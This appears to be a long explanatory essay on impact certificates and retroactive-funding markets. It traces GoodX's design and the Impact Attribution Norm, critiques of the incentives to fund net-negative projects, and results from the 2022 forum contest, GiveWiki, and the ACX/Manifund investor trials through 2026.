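A reliable funder makes good projects attractive to investors, but it can also make terrible ones attractive, because investors can lose only their stake, however much harm the project does. GoodX called this the *distribution mismatch*.

In Alexander's example, a project costs $1 million and cures malaria in Senegal, which is worth $5 million. It also has a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, a loss of $100 million. By his calculation, the project's average value is $5 million minus $25 million, or −$20 million, so an ordinary charity would refuse to fund it.

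An investor who cares only about money would accept. He has a 75% chance of selling the certificate for $5 million and a 25% chance of getting nothing, so his expected payout is $3.75 million on a $1 million investment. The size of the harm doesn't change that figure, even if the side effects cost $100 billion.

Ordinary companies have a similar problem, since their shareholders aren't liable for everything the company does. Alexander thought that charities should meet a higher standard. A commenter on the EA Forum also pointed out that a startup usually grows if its product is good and stops if it is bad, and that people can sue it for harm. But a single dangerous experiment or publication may do all its damage before anyone can react.

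### The Impact Attribution Norm

GoodX's main defence was the Impact Attribution Norm, a rule for funders. Under this rule, a project is worth its ex ante value (what people could reasonably expect before the work began) or its ex post value (judged afterwards), whichever is lower. GoodX compared this to judging a doctor who prescribes, for a slight headache, a drug that kills 99 out of 100 patients. The doctor has acted wrongly even if the patient survives and the headache goes away.

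To apply the norm to Alexander's project, the funder estimates the project's value at the start and its value after the result, then takes the lower figure. If that figure is negative, the funder pays nothing.

| | No side effects (75%) | Side effects (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Ex post value | $5 million | −$100 million |
| Value under the norm | −$20 million | −$100 million |
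| Reward without the norm | $5 million | Nothing |
| Reward under the norm | Nothing | Nothing |

The investor now expects to get nothing back for his $1 million, so he doesn't invest. The rule deters him only if he believes in advance that every potential buyer will follow it.

Under the norm, GoodX also wanted funders to consider everyone affected, including animals and future people, and to offset benefits to some against harms to others. Otherwise funders could end up buying certificates from one charity for protecting predators and from another for making the same predators infertile to protect their prey, although the effects largely cancel out. GoodX also foresaw a hacker who regularly attacks cryptocurrency markets and then sells the impact of stopping. Funders following the norm compare the hacker's behaviour with what society would ordinarily expect, so refraining from an attack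 earns nothing. Issuers have to argue in their certificates that their projects meet all these conditions.

Taken literally, the norm also penalises harmless long shots. If a project has a 10% chance of success and no downside, its ex ante value is a tenth of what a success would be worth, and the reward can't exceed that. In the earlier example of a founder with no track record, Ivan needs at least $6.5 million for a success that costs him $1 million. Reto could pay this only if a success were worth at least $65 million. Yet GoodX thought its market was most suitable for such long shots.

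A weaker rule would avoid the problem by excluding projects that were harmful on average and valuing the rest by their results. GoodX's definition includes a sentence to this effect, but its explanations repeatedly use the lower of the two values.

### Givoli's objection

Ofer Givoli and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that nobody could rely on funders to follow the norm. Some funders would probably prefer a simpler rule, such as "buy impact that you like", and simple rules spread more easily. Cotton-Barratt had himself helped Drescher write the rules for certificates.

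Careful funders can't make up for careless ones, because the price of a certificate depends on the most generous buyer who may ever appear. In Alexander's example, the investor can expect to earn his 30% if he sees just a 35% chance that somebody will ignore the norm and pay $5 million for a good result. Givoli gave OpenAI as an illustration, without claiming that the company was harmful. Even if everyone in effective altruism thought that founding it was a mistake, investors who saw a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion for its certificates might value them at $100 million today.

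The Impact Markets team of Drescher, Christie and Brooks replied that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already reward whatever they liked. They also doubted that many investors would risk large sums on a funder who might never appear. Drescher compared the market to a bazaar whose owner worries about stolen goods. To avoid adding to theft, the owner only has to make the bazaar less convenient for thieves than the alternatives.

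Givoli answered that the thieves in this story already had other places to sell. No large retroactive market existed for work on threats to human survival, so many of GoodX's users would not have gambled elsewhere. He also asked why investors wouldn't buy risky certificates if funders were going to spend billions in five years. I think Givoli has the stronger argument, because GoodX needed investors to expect future buyers but couldn't control which buyers they expected.

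### What the safeguards leave unsolved

GoodX had always planned safeguards beyond the norm. It ran its marketplace on its own server and could hide or delete any certificate, limit resales, cap prices or shut everything down. It also offered to put Givoli and Cotton-Barratt on a committee to vet certificates. But the vetters would have to recognise dangerous projects in advance, and part of the market's appeal was that it spared funders from making predictions. Alexander hoped that spotting possible harms would be easier than predicting success. Givoli thought it extremely hard in fields such as AI and virology, where experts can't agree even afterwards whether a project helped. Vetting also protects only one marketplace. GoodX had written in March 2022 that it expected to eventually move to a blockchain, and Givoli feared a successor that nobody could shut down.

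Drescher wanted to limit the market at first to articles, papers and some books. She agreed that outreach campaigns and new organisations were a bad fit. This limit excludes many dangerous projects, but an article can be harmful if it explains how to make a virus more infectious. Excluding such topics would make the market safer, but it would also rule out much of the research GoodX most wanted to fund.

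GoodX also planned to reward people for exposing bad certificates by letting them sell certificates for their exposés. Somebody has to fund these rewards, and critics may hesitate to attack colleagues in a small community. Publicly explaining why an experiment is dangerous can also draw attention to it. GoodX had also considered letting critics bet against certificates, but this fails for the same reason that the gamble attracts investors. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending well, and its certificate would then sell for $1 million, the certificate is worth $100,000 to a trader, and anyone who bets on a lower price loses money on average.

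Even funders who try to follow the norm may misjudge a project they already know turned out well. Philip Trammell suggested that issuers register their certificates before starting work and open a prediction market on the project's value, so that funders could later look up what people had expected. This is the most direct answer to hindsight bias, but it works only if forecasters bet on the project's full value, including any harm. If they bet on the reward instead, Alexander's project would look excellent, because a reward can't be negative. Someone would also have to estimate the harm later to settle the bets, which would be impossible if the project caused human extinction.

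In the discussion under *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a commenter proposed requiring investors to put down a deposit that they would lose if the project caused harm. For Alexander's project, the deposit would have to be about $10 million to bring the expected return down to 30%, and an honest project that looked equally risky would have to tie up the same amount. Others suggested compulsory insurance, which Drescher liked because insurers would have a reason to check projects carefully. But *Toward Impact Markets* had already conceded that no realistic deposit could cover a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and an insurer couldn't cover one either.

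Drescher accepted that some harmful projects might get through. In *Dawn's (Denis's) Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets*, she wrote both sides of an imaginary debate with Givoli, who did not endorse the lines she gave him. Arguing her own side, she says that if GoodX rewarded a harmful project by mistake, it would announce that it would never pay for anything similar again. That might deter investors from backing similar projects, but it wouldn't undo the first one.

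Givoli and Cotton-Barratt thought the same incentive applied to GoodX itself. The founders might sell certificates for having created its market if it turned out well, but would owe nothing if it did great harm. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance. GoodX replied that its founders weren't trying to get rich and would never enter their own certificates in a contest they judged. It was also willing to keep its work on impact markets out of other people's contests if the consensus was that it should.

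## What happened when the design was tried

GoodX held its first live test in the summer of 2022, a contest with a budget of about $10,000 for posts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Authors could submit posts from May or June, and GoodX would offer to buy part of the certificate for each post it liked. GoodX and Austin Chen's company Manifold split the purchased shares equally. They played Reto's role from the earlier story and the authors played Alice's, but nobody played Ivan's because GoodX had left out seed investment for legal reasons.

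### Putting a price on forum posts

Drescher explained in *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* how GoodX set its offers. GoodX planned to compare the posts using the Utility Function Extractor, a tool for estimating how many times more valuable one thing is than another. Drescher found that she already had these numbers in her head. If she valued post B at ten times post A and post C at a hundred times post A, she simply worked out that C was worth ten times B. She stopped using the tool and typed her numbers into a spreadsheet. The judges averaged their results.

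To turn the comparison into dollars, GoodX estimated how much money and staff time it would have taken to find someone and commission a post of similar quality. It used the early budgets and output of Rethink Priorities as a rough guide. When in doubt, it chose the lower figure and expected authors to bargain.

GoodX couldn't afford whole certificates at these prices, so it offered to buy 20% of each one (20,000 shares) for the nine posts it picked. The offers roughly used up the budget, which means it must have valued the nine posts at about $50,000 in total and offered around $1,100 for each on average. It turned down one post because Drescher leaned towards thinking it was slightly harmful.

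Most authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. Drescher was pleasantly surprised, because authors she had dealt with earlier were too optimistic about the long-run value of their work to want to sell at such prices. But an author who had already published a post for free, and would still own 80% of the certificate, had little reason to refuse.

### Whether the prize caused the work

Only three of the 20 valid submissions (15%) were newly written, while GoodX had expected 40%. Drescher was fairly sure that the contest had caused those three posts. The other 17 already existed, so rewarding them could at best encourage future work.

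She concluded that a market needs some way to favour work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that seed investment was the best candidate. If Alice can pay for her project herself, she has no reason to sell shares cheaply before she starts. So if Ivan holds shares he bought at a low price, Reto can infer that Alice needed the money.

This is some evidence, but Alice might also sell because she prefers a small certain payment to a large uncertain one, or she might have found a grant if Ivan had said no. The contest's rules also explain part of the low figure, because GoodX deliberately accepted posts from the month before the contest began, which no prize could have prompted. If it had accepted only new posts, the share would have been 100% even without investors, although some of those posts would probably have appeared anyway.

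Like Christiano and Grace's trial in 2015, the contest couldn't test what distinguishes an impact market from an ordinary prize. Nobody risked money on predicting which posts GoodX would like, so the contest gave no evidence of whether Ivan can pick projects better than Reto.

### From certificates to donor scores

By April 2023, GoodX had dropped certificates from its plans. Founders didn't want to do the work of defining them, and the law restricted trade in them. Drescher also expected each market to be too small for much trading. Most projects needed $10,000 to $100,000 to start, and she thought that even the most successful would almost never be worth more than $1 million to $10 million, with only some of the shares in circulation. That is large enough for an auction but too small for a futures market. GoodX kept the old certificates online as an archive and said it might return to them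 if conditions changed. Until then, it would not allow trade in anything convertible into dollars.

The replacement was a website called AI Safety Impact Markets, which GoodX renamed GiveWiki later in 2023. A founder lists a project with little more than a title and a donation link, and can paste in an old grant application as the description. Donors give to the project directly and register their donations on the site. Once the project has produced something, evaluators give the project credits based on what they would have paid to make the work happen. Each donor earns a score that depends on the project's credits and on how early and how much they gave. The site ranks projects by the support they have received, and donations from high-scoring donors count for more.

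Drescher illustrated the scoring with an example in *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*. Alex gives to a project called Antiviral Algae on the first day, Avery gives on the second, and Ash gives a large sum on the third. Three other donors support Rainwater Refinement. The evaluators later give Antiviral Algae 200 points and Rainwater Refinement 100. Ash ranks first among the donors because the gift was large, and Alex ranks second for giving early. If Alex now supports a new project, that project rises in the ranking, and people without time for research may support it too.

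GiveWiki kept the original idea that some donors know things a large funder doesn't, and that evaluators can identify those donors by looking at finished work. It dropped the shares, so donors no longer had a claim on a later reward. Alex gives the money away and gets a reputation in return, or possibly a prize if a large funder decides to reward the top donors. This avoids the securities problem, but it gives profit-seeking investors no reason to take part. Drescher hoped to bring them back in a distant third phase, with tradable credits modelled on carbon credits.

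A donor's score is also an imperfect measure of judgement. As the example shows, a rich donor can outrank a perceptive one. Drescher knew this and was trying out a score that ignored the size of gifts. Points from different projects also add up, so a donor can rise in the ranking by giving early to many projects and being right about a few.

In 2023 GoodX advertised GiveWiki by announcing that donors with a total budget of $391,000, and later about $614,000, wanted to use the site. This was the sum of the annual donation budgets that about 50 people had stated when they registered their interest. GoodX neither held this money nor paid it out. It told users that registering their donations might redirect a fraction of the money, probably less than 10%, to a better project.

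GoodX's latest known ranking is *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*, from late 2023. It covers 92 donors and 33 projects with scores above zero. Only 36 donors had supplied their own records, and GoodX took much of the rest from public grant data. In GoodX's third evaluation round, held around the same time, AI Safety Events, which organises meetings for researchers, received the second-highest number of credits. It was missing from the top recommendations because GoodX had too little data on who had donated to it. The round also had too few evaluators. They had planned to score individual papers and events, but only two of these received more than two evaluations, so GoodX used rough credits for whole projects instead. It is unclear whether GiveWiki still operates as of December 2026.

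### The 2023 trial with investors

Alexander and Manifold ran the experiment that GoodX had not been able to. In March 2023 they promised to spend at least $20,000 on certificates for successful forecasting projects, and accredited investors funded 18 projects, hoping to sell them the certificates. Six months later, five judges valued the results, and Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he would buy at the median of their valuations.

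At those prices, only one project made money for its investors. He and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, so three of the 18 projects made money. The table shows these three and one that lost money.

| Project | Investors paid | Investors received | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality course at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 | 25 times |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 | 1.8 times |
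| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets | $4,000 | $6,900 | 1.7 times |
| Study of long-term forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 | 0.7 times |

Investors spent $33,220 altogether, and the organisers paid about $31,000 for the certificates. Part of that $31,000 went to founders who had kept shares. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio alone were due $4,324, so investors got back at most about $26,800 and lost at least 19% in half a year. Without the Maryland course, they would have lost at least 41%.

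The limited prize money made some loss for investors likely. Alexander had warned that he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000, but the prices investors paid implied that all the certificates together were worth $45,000. He had described this crowding problem a year earlier, and it appeared with only 18 projects.

The trial also cast doubt on the idea that finished work is easy to judge. Max Morawski, who taught the Maryland course, expected about ten students and got 60. In one rough calculation, Alexander assumed that a few of them would go on to donate or work for a good cause, and valued the course at $100,000. He distrusted that figure, and most judges settled on $5,000 to $10,000. They disagreed even more about Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all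 18 projects combined, but the median was $1,000. Mehta hadn't finished, so the judges had to predict whether he would succeed, which an impact market was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander offered to let Mehta and his main investor turn down the $1,000 and return when the project was done, for an award between $0 and $10,000.

Investors and judges also valued projects differently. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise real-money prediction markets on the betting site Polymarket. The project went as planned, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many similar markets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs without anyone having to agree on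 the whole project's value.

Morawski, by contrast, had sold his entire certificate for $300, so all $7,500 went to his investor. Alexander invited him to ask for money to cover some of his other expenses. Alexander rated the trial four out of ten. He was pleased that it had worked at all and that nobody had complained of being cheated. But he and Chen doubted many of the investors' choices, which he found "pretty damning" because the market was supposed to fund what the final buyers would value.

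### Smaller experiments and the 2024 market

Astral Codex Ten also published Manifold's own lessons from the trial, which were to admit unaccredited investors, evaluate projects more often and give founders more support. Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold, tested some of these changes between November 2023 and February 2024 in a fund for projects that helped Manifold's community. It reported the results in *Manifund Q1 Retro* (2024).

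Manifund made offers every month instead of once at the end. Each offer covered only the work done so far. Holders expected the finished project to be worth more, so nobody sold until the last round. Manifund also added an automated market maker, a program that buys and sells shares at any time. Prices were too high, perhaps because people who didn't own shares had no way to bet against a project.

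Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, and the best ones had received no money from investors. This counts against Drescher's argument from the 2022 contest, because a funder who used seed investment as a sign of worthwhile new work would have passed over the best projects. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. An essay competition with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors.

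The largest trial began in March 2024. Alexander had received 351 proposals for that year's ACX Grants and could fund only about a tenth of them, so he invited the rest to raise money from investors. About 140 applicants qualified and were interested, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when Astral Codex Ten announced the market. The next round of ACX Grants and four charitable funds had agreed to consider the results a year later as possible buyers. Two of the funds focus on the long-term future, one on animal welfare and one on building up the effective altruism movement. Anyone could invest, but would receive their winnings as credit they could only give to charity. Alexander said he wouldn't buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price.

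The buyers were supposed to treat a finished project like a grant application that was certain to succeed. In Alexander's example, a fund that would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success would pay $40,000 after it succeeded. That price is the same as Reto's maximum in GoodX's profit test, so the terms were about as generous to investors as Reto could afford.

Investors still showed less interest than Manifund had hoped. They funded 12 projects with about $50,000, at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so they owned only a quarter of the shares. If a buyer would have given each project a grant equal to what it raised, investors would break even only if their picks were four times as likely to succeed as the buyer had thought. They also had to choose from projects that Alexander had already turned down.

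Part of the money came from a programme that Manifund started halfway through to increase participation. It gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and the programme's donor gave one of them another $5,000 to invest because of his thoughtful comments. The volunteers helped allocate about $17,000, roughly a third of everything invested. Most enjoyed it and gave founders detailed feedback, but some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Manifund called the programme a huge success, though it looks more like a success for small-scale grantmaking than for investment. Manifund had become less excited about certificates overall and still hadn't found a case where they led to better funding decisions.

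### What became of the projects and the idea

The buyers have been slow to act. In its pitch to investors, *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, Manifund promised a review after a year. In the summer of 2025, Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) that he had forgotten about the participants until Chen reminded him, and he opened a form for them to request payment. That October, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he hadn't got to the certificates yet and that the next grants round would probably begin in late 2026 or early 2027. As of December 2026, neither he nor Manifund appears to have announced any purchases. An investor who could have earned 30% a year elsewhere would by now need to double their money to match that return.

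Manifund has moved on to other kinds of grantmaking. In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), one of its founders wrote that he had proposed a conference session that year on the future of impact markets and nobody signed up, even though Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers. He still considered such markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but wrote that the plan to prove their value through small tests "didn't pan out". People with the skills of a good startup investor are scarce, and the sums were too small to justify the complication.

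His main alternative was for charitable founders to set up ordinary companies, which can sell stock to early supporters and later accept prizes from large funders. GoodX had considered a similar plan in 2022 as a fallback if certificates ran into legal trouble. This approach needs no new legal instrument, but someone still has to pay for the finished work. In the discussion under *What happened to impact markets?*, a commenter objected that investors have little incentive unless they are sure of that payment, and that most of the funded work would have happened anyway. The commenter suggested limiting a market to, for example, the graduates of one fellowship. The founder found this reasonable but thought that a narrow enough market would just become a prize.

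For now, Manifund plans demonstrations with fake dollars. In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), it calculated what early donors to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026, a newer organisation called Resolution, founded partly by people from Timaeus, received $160 million. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit, its donors' money would have grown 53-fold, and Manifund's own $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million. But the 20% is a guess, and at 5% the return would be about 13-fold. The calculation also treats a large grant as a successful result, although Resolution's funders were paying for work it had yet to do.
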